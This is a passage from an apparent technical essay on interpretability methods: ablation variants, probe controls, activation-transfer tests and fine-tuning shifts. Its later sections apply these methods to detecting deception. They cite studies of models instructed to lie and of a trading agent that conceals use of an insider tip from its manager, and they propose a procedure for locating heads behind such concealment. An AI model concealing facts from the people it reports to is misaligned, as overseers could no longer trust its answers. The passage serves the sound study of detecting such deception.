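For the median component, a better constant would eliminate two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Using the mean-ablation gap to measure lost information would therefore overstate the loss threefold, and using the zero-ablation gap would overstate it ninefold. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual ablation in how it ranked components, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

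Even the best constant can insert some misinformation. No neutral value exists if every value a component can write is strong evidence for some particular input. Li and Janson also warn that tuned constants may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. This is a bigger worry when an experimenter tunes constants for hundreds of components at once than for only one.

Like the mean test on massive activations, optimal ablation can identify a bias-like role only when combined with zero ablation. This is because the optimal ablation gap is zero both for a head that always adds 100 and for a head that the model never uses. Li and Janson want to measure informational importance, so zero is the right result for both heads.

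### A linear example

To make the comparison exact, suppose a component adds m + v·z to the model's output, where m is its offset, z varies between inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and v sets the size of the variation. Suppose also that nothing else in the model responds to the component, and that damage is measured as the expected squared change in the output.

Zero ablation removes m + v·z, so the error is

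E[(m + v·z)²] = m² + 2mv·E[z] + v²·E[z²] = m² + v².

Replacing the output with a constant c gives

E[(m + v·z − c)²] = (m − c)² + v².

This is smallest at c = m. Mean ablation is therefore optimal here, with an error of v². Finally, a swap with an independent input, whose value is z′, gives

E[(v·z − v·z′)²] = v²·(E[z²] + E[z′²] − 2·E[z·z′]) = 2v².

The swap does twice as much damage as the mean although both remove the same information. The extra v² is inserted misinformation.

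| Component | Zero | Mean | Independent swap | Swap minus zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3, v = 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | −8 |
| m = 0.5, v = 2 | 4.25 | 4 | 8 | 3.75 |

Zero-ablating the component with m = 3 causes more than twice as much error as zero-ablating the one with m = 0.5, but 90% of that error comes from the offset. The component with m = 0.5 passes on four times as much variance, and its offset accounts for only 6% of its zero-ablation error. In this linear setting, zero and mean ablation are enough to separate the offset from the input-specific information, because the mean-ablation error is v², and subtracting it from the zero-ablation error leaves m².

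### How real models depart from the example

If GPT-2 behaved like the linear example, the optimal gap would be 100% of the mean gap and 50% of the resample gap. Li and Janson measured 33.0% and 17.7%. The comparison is rough because they used KL divergence and the example uses squared error, but the mean is still far from the best constant for many components.

Mean ablation can mislead when the mean is a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component writes 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later unit computes the absolute value, which is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which changes the unit's output from 1 to 0 on every input. This result would suggest that the component carries information that the model depends on, but replacing the component's output with a constant 1 or −1 leaves the unit's output unchanged.

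García-Carrasco and colleagues show that constants can replace most of a model's attention heads on a narrow task. They went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and permanently replaced each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym. With mean ablation, they kept all the MLPs but only 2 of the 144 attention heads, and accuracy on the validation set was 100%. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they removed more than about 20% of the parameters, not counting the embeddings. Some of the 142 replaced heads therefore apparently contributed to the task through their constants.

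Earlier researchers had identified eight heads as the circuit for acronyms, meaning the part of the model that produces them. Across five runs, the pruned models kept on average only 20% of those heads and were still right 99.92% of the time. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that other kinds of ablation had made some heads look important when their mean output would have been enough. Other heads in the circuit may have contributed very little. All the prompts in this task have the same form and length, so a head whose output is constant on them may vary a great deal in ordinary text.

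Mean ablation can also miss differences that zero ablation shows. In a pilot with a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, *Thinking Sparks!* compared matched groups of five heads and found that mean ablation often barely distinguished them. Its main experiments therefore use zero ablation, and the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when nothing takes their place. The model may depend partly on the heads' constant offsets.

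Counterfactual ablation was less disruptive than zero or mean ablation on GPT-2's name-completion prompts, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduced accuracy more than either method when applied to selected neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The paper attributes this to the replacement being "actively misleading", since it comes from an input with a different answer and pushes the model towards that answer. In the name-completion experiments, the counterfactual inputs contained random new names, so the replacement did not favour the wrong name in the original sentence. It is therefore hard to judge how severe a counterfactual ablation is without knowing how the experimenters wrote the alternative inputs.

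Duplicated information causes a more basic problem. Suppose three components each write 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, and a later unit switches on if their sum is at least 1. Setting one component to zero, or to its mean of 0.5, never changes the unit's output. But when the signal is absent, replacing one component's 0 with the 1 it writes on an input with the signal switches the unit on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effects of swapping and of removal depend on different quantities, and traces the disagreement to this kind of redundancy. A small optimal gap is therefore weak evidence that a component carries no information, and the experimenter must also replace the possible duplicates at the same time.

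A large effect also needs to be compared with the effect of removing components chosen for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. Zeroing a task's own components reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's components did. With a different method of selecting components, the difference was 5.4 points. The damage was also shared across tasks under mean ablation, so missing offsets alone do not explain it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, including 14 MLPs and an attention head that acts as a sink. Removing such components damages almost anything the model does, so a drop in performance on a deception task, for example, would not show that a component handles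 deception.

### Comparing a swap with a removal

Guo and colleagues test a component's role by comparing the effect of swapping its output with the effect of removing it. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, is named after the Sobol indices that statisticians use to divide the variance of an output among its causes. For each prompt, they record the margin Y, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. They then replace a component's output at the last token, once with its output on a donor prompt and once with zero, and record the margin each time.

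The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in margin and in how strongly each layer directly affects the answer. This matching is meant to keep the inserted output close to what later layers normally receive, while still allowing the prompt's content to differ.

Two indices put the results on a common scale:

S_swap = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2·Var(Y)),

S_zero = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / (2·Var(Y)).

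The denominator is the expected squared difference between the margins of two independent prompts. An index of 1 therefore means that replacing this one component moves the margin as much as replacing the entire prompt would. The test statistic is the signed difference

δ = S_swap − S_zero.

Guo and colleagues classify the component as a content channel if δ is positive, which means that wrong content does more damage than no content. If δ is negative, they classify it as a substrate, meaning that the computation needs it regardless of the content it carries. They flag a result as invalid if either index exceeds 1, because a true Sobol index cannot.

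They applied the method to the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using 500 prompt pairs per task. In the factual recall task, the model's top choice to follow "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was the correct word, "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. Over all pairs, the first MLP had the largest swap index of the 24 components, with δ = 0.103, and its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. It had ranked 9th, 11th and 13th on three standard importance scores.

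Each factual prompt combines a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, with a relation, such as "is owned by", and further swaps showed which of the two a component mainly passes on. The first MLP's swap index was 0.214 when the donor differed in both, 0.172 when it had the same subject, and 0.081 when it had the same relation. The first MLP therefore passes on mainly the relation. The pattern was reversed in the tenth attention layer, where donors with the same subject reduced the index from 0.067 to 0.014.

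To check whether later layers use this content, Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP's output while holding the late layers' outputs at their original values. Holding them fixed removed 82% of the swap's squared effect on the margin, so most of the effect passes through later processing rather than going straight along the residual stream to the output.

On indirect-object prompts, the first MLP's δ was −0.122, while the tenth attention layer had the highest δ, 0.446. The first MLP thus counts as a content channel on one task and as a substrate on the other.

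Ranking components by their swap effects has some practical value, but the results are mixed. When the team kept only the two components with the largest swap indices and zeroed the other 22, the model got 70.0% of factual prompts right, compared with 57.4% when they chose the two by zero ablation. With four components, the zero-ablation ranking was slightly better, at 78.0% against 75.4%, and with eight the two rankings were nearly equal.

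### What the sign of the difference depends on

In the linear example with independent donors,

δ = (2v² − (m² + v²)) / (2·Var(Y)) = (v² − m²) / (2·Var(Y)).

The sign shows whether the variation or the offset has the larger square. Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, with error terms for departures from linearity and for interactions between content and offset. The size of these errors cannot be observed in a real model. Their simulations agree with the formula, but the variation was larger than the offset in every case they simulated. They have not tested whether the method correctly identifies components for which the offset is larger, which is the case that matters for finding bias-like roles.

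Even if the formula holds exactly, a negative δ does not mean that the output is constant. A component with m = 3 and v = 2 has a δ numerator of −5, while one with m = 0.5 and v = 1 has a numerator of 0.75. Yet the first passes on four times as much variance, and replacing its output with the mean does four times as much damage. A negative δ shows that the output is sensitive to deletion, but calling the component bias-like also requires evidence that a constant can replace its output.

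Something similar seems to happen in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the other model that Guo and colleagues studied. On factual recall, inserting another prompt's output at the first attention layer moved the margin more than at any of the other 55 components, so the layer's output cannot be constant. Its δ was also strongly negative. The paper describes the layer as substrate-like, but a large offset together with a large variation would explain both the swap effect and the negative δ.

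The validity flag can also exclude bias-like components. In the linear example, a component with m = 3 and v = 1 has a zero-ablation error of 10. If the margin's total variance is 4, its zero index is 10/8 = 1.25, and the method excludes the component as invalid. The index exceeds 1 because the component has a large offset, not because the intervention failed. The upper limit of 1 is derived for replacing a variable with an independent draw from its own distribution, and zero need not be such a draw. In GPT-2 the flag excluded 3 of the 72 combinations of component and task, all in the first layer. For one of them, the first MLP on a pattern-copying task, a swap moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th. That looks like a real breakdown, but it is worth running a mean ablation on any excluded component before discarding it.

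### Why the mean-ablation check is weak support

A component may never output zero, so S_zero could be measuring the effect of an unnatural input. To address this, Guo and colleagues repeat the factual-recall comparison with the mean in place of zero. The difference S_swap − S_mean was 0.067 for the first MLP and 0.011 for the tenth attention layer. Both are positive, as before, and they conclude that the classification does not depend on the deletion method.

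In the linear example, however, this difference could not have been negative. An independent swap has an error of 2v² and mean ablation has an error of v², so

S_swap − S_mean = v² / (2·Var(Y)).

This is positive for every component with any variation, including one with m = 100 and v = 1, because the offset no longer appears in it. Using the mean instead of zero as the replacement therefore changes the test from a comparison between offset and variation to a check for any variation. A positive result supports the claim that the component varies in a way that affects the margin, but it does not confirm that the variation outweighs the offset.

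Correlated donors change this. Let ρ be the correlation between z and the donor's value z′. The swap error becomes

E[(v·z − v·z′)²] = 2v²(1 − ρ),

and so

S_swap − S_mean = v²(1 − 2ρ) / (2·Var(Y)).

This is negative when ρ is above 0.5, because the donor's output is then a better estimate of the original output than the mean is. Matching donors to the original prompt could produce such a correlation, but apparently did not in the experiment, since the first MLP's swap index was 0.170 with matched donors and 0.167 with random ones. The mean-ablation check therefore had little chance of failing, at least if the model was close to linear.

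Correlated donors also affect the comparison with zero ablation. For the component with m = 0.5 and v = 2, whose variation clearly dominates, a correlation of ρ = 0.6 reduces the swap error from 8 to 3.2. This is below the zero-ablation error of 4.25, so δ becomes negative. An experimenter could therefore misclassify a content channel as a substrate by choosing donors that are too similar to the original input. Donors with the same relation reduced the first MLP's swap index to 0.081, close to the zero index of about 0.078 in the main experiment, so δ would have been almost zero with such donors.

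The results of the check also conflict with the linear example, in which mean ablation can never do more damage than zero ablation because v² cannot exceed m² + v². The first MLP had a mean index of 0.103, and its zero index on the same pairs works out at 0.078. For the tenth attention layer, the values were 0.027 and 0.009. Mean ablation therefore did more damage than zero ablation in both components, although Guo and colleagues describe it as the gentler method. The margin must depend on these outputs non-linearly, or more strongly for some prompts than for others. Either would weaken the case for reading the sign of δ as a comparison of v² with m².

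A swap may also not have been necessary to discover the first MLP's importance, since mean ablation ranked it first as well. The discussion of that result implies that zero ablation did too, but elsewhere the paper ranks the MLP ninth under zero ablation. The two statements may refer to different measures. In the pruning test, the zero-ablation ranking uses the average drop in the margin, in which rises and falls cancel. For the linear component, this average is m regardless of v, whereas the average squared change is m² + v². If the ninth place came from the same kind of average, squaring the changes would have moved the MLP up the ranking without any donors.

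### Combining the results

Several replacements together support firmer conclusions than any one alone. The table assumes that all the gaps are measured on the same inputs with the same measure of loss, and that the swap uses independent donors.

| Zero gap | Optimal gap | Swap gap | Most likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Small | Bias-like |
| Large | Large | Large | Information-carrying, possibly with an important offset |
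| Small | Small | Small | Little used on this task |
| Small | Small | Large | Information that other components duplicate, or misinformation that the swap inserts |

The optimal gap is the smallest of the three, so it can't be large when the zero or swap gap is small. If it appears to be, gradient descent has probably failed to find the best constant. To decide what counts as large, experimenters can compare each set of components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, as Li and Subramani do.

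The choice of inputs and loss can change a result as easily as the choice of replacement can. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that ablation studies often do not state their replacement value, metric or reference distribution explicitly. For a monitor, the replacement means should come from the traffic it will score, as when measuring offsets, with a separate mean for each context that has a different offset.

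The best-controlled comparisons come from small models predicting a single token. Li and Janson compared components one by one in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and the larger of the two models that Guo and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion. Guo and colleagues also replaced outputs only at the last position of the prompt. They propose extending the margin to a whole sequence by summing the differences in score for each token, but have not tried it. A deceptive reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and a component may supply a constant at some of them and information at others.

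## Checking that a component carries what a probe can read from it

Ablation can show that later layers use the variation in a component's output, but not which part of it they use. Suppose later layers use only the role coordinate of the toy component and ignore the honesty coordinate. Replacing the output with a constant would change the model's behaviour, and a probe could read honesty perfectly from the original output. An experimenter with both results might wrongly conclude that the honesty information in the component affects whether the model lies.

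A monitor can raise correct alarms using information that the model ignores. Later training could then change the model's behaviour without changing the monitor's score, or the reverse.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also be accurate because it has memorised labels for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, an older language model. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that label. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

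| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

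Control tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy may also depend on the activations. Low selectivity may therefore just mean that the activations identify words well.

The random labels should be assigned according to whatever feature the probe might use as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when moved into another prompt. Hidden states from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263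 in the other. For a deception probe, the obvious shortcut is the system prompt, so a suitable control would give each system prompt a random label.

### Removing the property

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations of BERT, which predicts words from the text around them. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the probe's directions out of the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

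Deleting many directions can hurt a model's performance whatever information they contain, so one control was to delete an equal number of random directions. Another was to give the property back to the model as an explicit extra input and retrain the later layers. If performance returns, the loss of that property can account for the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, original | Property removed | Random directions removed |
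|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues first tested BERT when it could see the word it had to predict. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase more accurately than constant guessing, which scored 59.3%, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. When they hid the word, removing the same information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. So the same model may use a property on one task but not on another.

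The result depends heavily on the method of removal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the experiments. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions the probes had found, because the repeated projections had deleted almost everything. For grammatical dependencies, the original method needed 779 projections and reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. Projecting out only the differences between class means removed 41 directions and left accuracy at 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT uses this information, but much less than the original drop suggested.

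An experimenter can also delete too little. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation (y, y), which stores the same label twice. Projecting out the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read y from the second. In Jiang's experiments with small sequence models, a new probe nearly always recovered the original accuracy after one direction was deleted. Experimenters should train a new probe after every removal, and should only claim that the property is gone if that probe fails.

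In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was told to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When they deleted 16 features that affected both the probe and the model's answer, 13% of the answers flipped. Deleting 16 features that mainly affected the probe flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. Of the 90 flips that the shared features caused among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False". Part of this shift may come from losing the features' average contribution. Mean ablation would test this.

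### Four tests of a claimed role

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) asks for evidence that a component's output carries the same information when moved into a different prompt, as well as evidence that the model uses the component. For example, if an attention head carries a request to add, its output should still carry that request when moved into a prompt that asks for subtraction. This test follows three more common ones.

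| Test | What the experimenter does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Sets the head's output to zero | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Trains a probe on the head's output | The output differs with the property |
| Repair within the same prompt | Zeroes the head, then restores its original output at some positions | The behaviour needs the head at those positions |
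| Transfer to another prompt | Moves the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The output carries the operation, provided that the controls have a smaller effect |

The study covers Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of short tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke zeroed attention heads one at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head counted as selective if zeroing it reduced performance on one family more than on any other. A control family of factual questions brought the total to 18 combinations of model and family, and Quirke found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of them.

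Probes identified the family from these sets with 76% to 93% accuracy. However, randomly chosen heads from the same layers did as well or better on a related measure of how separable the families were. The model depends unusually heavily on the selected heads, but a probe apparently can't read more from them than from other heads in the same layers.

### The clock-time example

The clock-time prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, which ask what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time, looked like a promising case. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop for any other prompt family was 0.486 nats. Quirke then restored the leading head's original output over the second half of the prompt, which undid 82% of the damage from zeroing that head. Restoring it at the answer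 positions undid only 6%. So the model needs this head while processing the question.

Suppose the target prompt asks for the time 2 hours before 7:00, which is 5:00, and the source prompt asks for the time 2 hours after 7:00, which is 9:00. If the head carries the operation, moving its output from the source to the target should make the model add, so 9:00 should become more likely. When Quirke moved the head's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209 nats.

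But it rose by 1.338 nats in a control where the source and target required the same operation and differed only in surface form, so the head had no new operation to transfer. If the effects add up, the operation itself contributed 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129 nats. Quirke gives only point estimates here, so the negative sign could be noise, but a head that carried the operation should have produced a clear positive difference.

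Impossible answers and distractors in the answer format also became more likely. The head seems to bring over a broad mixture of the source prompt's context. It is in the model's first layer, where a head can only mix the embeddings of individual tokens, so it may just be copying in some of the source prompt's words. Later layers do respond to what varies in this head, so it does carry information, but it would be a mistake to call that information "add" or "subtract".

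A same-answer control uses a source with the same answer but a different operation, such as 4 + 5 in place of 3 × 3. If both sources raise the score for 9 equally, the head may be carrying the answer rather than the operation. A matched-random control makes a random change of the same size, which shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. Putting the target's own activations back should change nothing, so a change suggests a bug in the code.

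Quirke also requires the model's top-ranked answer to change, because small shifts in probability are easy to produce. In another Qwen head, a subspace related to ordering raised the source answer by 0.222 nats but never changed the top-ranked answer, even on prompts where the top answers were nearly tied.

### When moving the output does nothing

Two of the heads that failed the transfer test behaved differently from the clock-time head. Zeroing one of them, in Mistral, did 0.453 nats of damage on date prompts, and restoring it during the prompt repaired all of the damage. Yet moving its output from a prompt with the opposite request changed the source answer by only 0.001 nats. The other head, in Llama, showed the same pattern on digit prompts.

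A head with a constant output would produce these same results. If the head writes the same vector m on every date prompt, zeroing its output removes m and the repair puts m back. Moving its output between date prompts replaces m with m, so nothing changes. A probe could also identify the task family from the head's output if the head writes a different constant on arithmetic prompts. A bias-like component can therefore pass the first three tests.

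The inert transfers don't prove that these two heads are bias-like. Their outputs may vary with something that the matched prompts share, such as the dates themselves, or other heads may duplicate the information about the request. Mean ablation over the task family would help tell these cases apart.

### Function vectors as a positive control

A failed transfer means little unless the same procedure succeeds when a transferable state is present. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found such states. They gave models prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then inserted each average into prompts with shuffled examples to find the heads that did most to restore the correct answer. The task's function vector is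 the sum of those heads' averages. For GPT-J, they used ten of the model's 448 heads.

Adding this vector at a middle layer makes a model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

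An antonym vector is a constant offset across antonym prompts, but across a mixture of tasks it identifies the task. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each head's output from its average attention and subtract that prediction from the actual output. The remainder, averaged over a task's prompts, still works as a function vector.

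In Quirke's study, a function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task, so the method can detect at least one kind of transferable state. But when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. The head transfers are all of this harder kind, because the target prompt already specifies another operation.

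Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract digits, looked for a state that could override the prompt, and found a strong one in one of three training runs. Adding the difference between the mean states for the two operations raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random vector of the same size. This shows an override is possible in principle, but the state was in the residual stream of a tiny model, not in an attention head.

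A function vector from one setting may not work in another. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mainly at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that they did not work in Gemma 3 on prompts without examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The positive control should therefore use the same model, token position and prompt format as the main test.

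### What success and failure leave open

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and none of the tested heads cleanly transferred an operation. This supports the claim that passing the other three tests does not guarantee transfer, since one clear exception refutes a guarantee. The models might still have a transferable state for the operation, carried by an MLP, a direction in the residual stream or a larger group of heads. A head might also carry the operation in a form that works only with the rest of its original prompt.

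An extension to two-step sums tested directions in Qwen's residual stream. A probe could easily read whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. With so few trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 10.9%, so the result rules out only a large effect at the layer and positions tested.

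A successful intervention can also mislead, especially when an experimenter moves only part of a component's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units. The first stores the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always inactive, and the third produces the output. Moving activations along the sum of the first two units switches on the second, and the output changes as if the experimenter had moved the third. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that on GPT-2's name-completion task, a misleading direction of this kind reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas moving the whole MLP's output increased it by 8%. A larger effect from part of the output than from the whole is a reason for suspicion, although researchers disagree about whether such effects can still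 be meaningful.

### Testing for intent to deceive

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed Llama 2 70B to lie about simple statements, which reduced its accuracy on scientific facts to 4.4%. Replacing the outputs of 46 heads in the lying runs with their outputs from honest runs raised it to 83.0%. But honest and lying runs on the same statement differ in their final answer as well as in their honesty, so the heads might carry information about either.

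Using a different statement in the donor run can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the model is told to lie about a true statement in the target run, so it answers "False". The table shows what the model should answer after the swap if the heads carry only one kind of information.

| Donor run | If the heads carry honesty | If they carry the statement's truth | If they carry the final answer |
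|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true statement | True | False | True |
| Honest, false statement | True | True | False |
| Lying, false statement | False | True | True |
| Lying, another true statement | False | False | False |

The lying donors are same-computation controls, and the honest donor with a false statement is a same-answer control. Only heads that carry honesty would switch the answer with each honest donor but with neither lying donor.

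Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, replaced heads' outputs in honest runs with their mean outputs from lying runs. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost none. If the mean covers true and false statements equally, the individual answers average out. But the replacement also removes what the heads carry about the current statement, which could by itself weaken the model's preference for the correct answer. Inserting the mean from honest runs instead would measure that loss.

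These experiments concern instructions to lie, and testing for intent to deceive needs a narrower contrast. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether a model's preference for a false answer depends on whether the answer could mislead anyone. In one scenario, a trading agent has used an inside tip, and its manager, Amy, asks whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. When Amy did not already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B than when she did. For negatively framed questions, these differences fell to 8 points and 1 point, respectively.

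This scenario suggests the following procedure:

1. **Confirm the behaviour.** Check that the model conceals more when Amy is unaware, using the exact wording of the later tests. Without a difference there is nothing to transfer.
2. **Choose the heads on other scenarios.** Replace heads with zero and with their means, so as not to select them for their offsets. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that mean ablation stopped revealing a shared set of lying and sycophancy heads at 70 billion parameters, probably because other parts duplicate them. In large models, a small effect at this step should not exclude a head.
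3. **Move the outputs.** The donor prompt says that Amy is unaware, and the target says that she already knows. Everything else stays the same, and the two descriptions have equal length so that the tokens line up. Move the heads' outputs from the question onwards, and then repeat the test in the opposite direction.
4. **Run the controls.** A donor in which Amy knows about a different trade tests for broad context. A donor in which Amy is unaware but Alpha received no tip makes "No" an honest answer. If this donor increases concealment as much, the heads may carry the word "No" or Amy's ignorance, and not an intent to mislead her. Random heads with outputs of similar size test for general disturbance.
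5. **Measure the preference before sampling.** Use the score for the concealing answer minus the score for the truthful one, and subtract the largest change among the controls. Report how often the preferred answer switches. In a separate test, Shkolnikov found that sampling could produce false answers even when the model preferred the true one, so counting lies in the generated text is not enough.
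6. **Check that a transfer is possible.** Move the whole residual stream at the same positions. If even this does not increase concealment, the failure of a few heads is uninformative.

A head that passed this test would carry something that makes the model conceal information when concealment can mislead. The objective behind the concealment could still come from the prompt or from patterns in the training data. Neither Shkolnikov's experiments nor moving activations between these prompts could show that a deceptive objective belonged to the model itself.

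## Finding a constant shift left by fine-tuning

Moving activations between prompts can reveal only what differs between them. If fine-tuning has made a model more willing to conceal information in every conversation, that tendency is present in the activations from both the donor and target prompts, so moving them leaves it in place. To find it, researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

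### Comparing two models on the same text

Let h₀(x) be the original model's activation at some layer and token position of a text x, and h₁(x) the fine-tuned model's activation at the same place. The change is

d(x) = h₁(x) − h₀(x).

Averaging d(x) over many texts gives the mean difference d̄, which is the offset of the change. The texts should be unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Otherwise, a shift that occurs only on the training topic would look like one that occurs everywhere.

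The ratio R² from the section on measurement can be calculated for d(x) instead of the activations to measure how much of the change is one fixed vector. A value near 1 means that fine-tuning adds almost the same vector to every text. Adding d̄ to the original model tests whether a constant is enough to produce the trained behaviour, and removing the shift from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The shift can be removed by subtracting d̄, which removes only the constant, or by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along d̄ with the original model's. Replacement also removes any variation along that direction, so it is a weaker test of constancy.

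The choice of layer matters because later layers process the shift. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added a constant vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the resulting shift at each token with the average shift. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later, then declined, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end of the model. A shift that is constant at the layer where fine-tuning introduces it can therefore look input-dependent a few layers later.

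Mean differences at neighbouring layers also overlap, since the residual stream carries an early shift forward. Adding the mean difference at four layers in a row would add much of the same shift four times. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a study of image and video generators. They work through the layers in order and measure each difference with the earlier vectors already added.

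### Constant shifts and out-of-context reasoning

Wang and colleagues looked for constant shifts behind out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model can state or use a conclusion that no single training example contains. In one task, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked the model which city this was. In another, they trained it on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and asked it to describe the function. In a third, they trained it to choose the riskier of two options and asked it to describe its attitude to risk.

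For their most detailed analysis, the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the MLP output matrix of a single layer. Such an adapter can push the activations in up to 64 independent directions. To see how many it used, they recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They skipped early tokens because the added vectors sometimes spike there. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of recorded vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore pushed the activations along almost the same line on related and unrelated text, although two texts are a small sample of possible inputs.

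Wang and colleagues then turned the adapter's outputs into a single fixed vector. They took either the first principal component of the outputs or the average of their directions, and scaled it to the adapter's average output along that direction. For the function f(x) = 3x + 2, these extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch by gradient descent matched or beat LoRA on every task except a backdoor task.

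A constant can therefore account for much of this generalisation. In the city and function tasks, however, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the intervention as a whole depends on the input even though the vector is constant.

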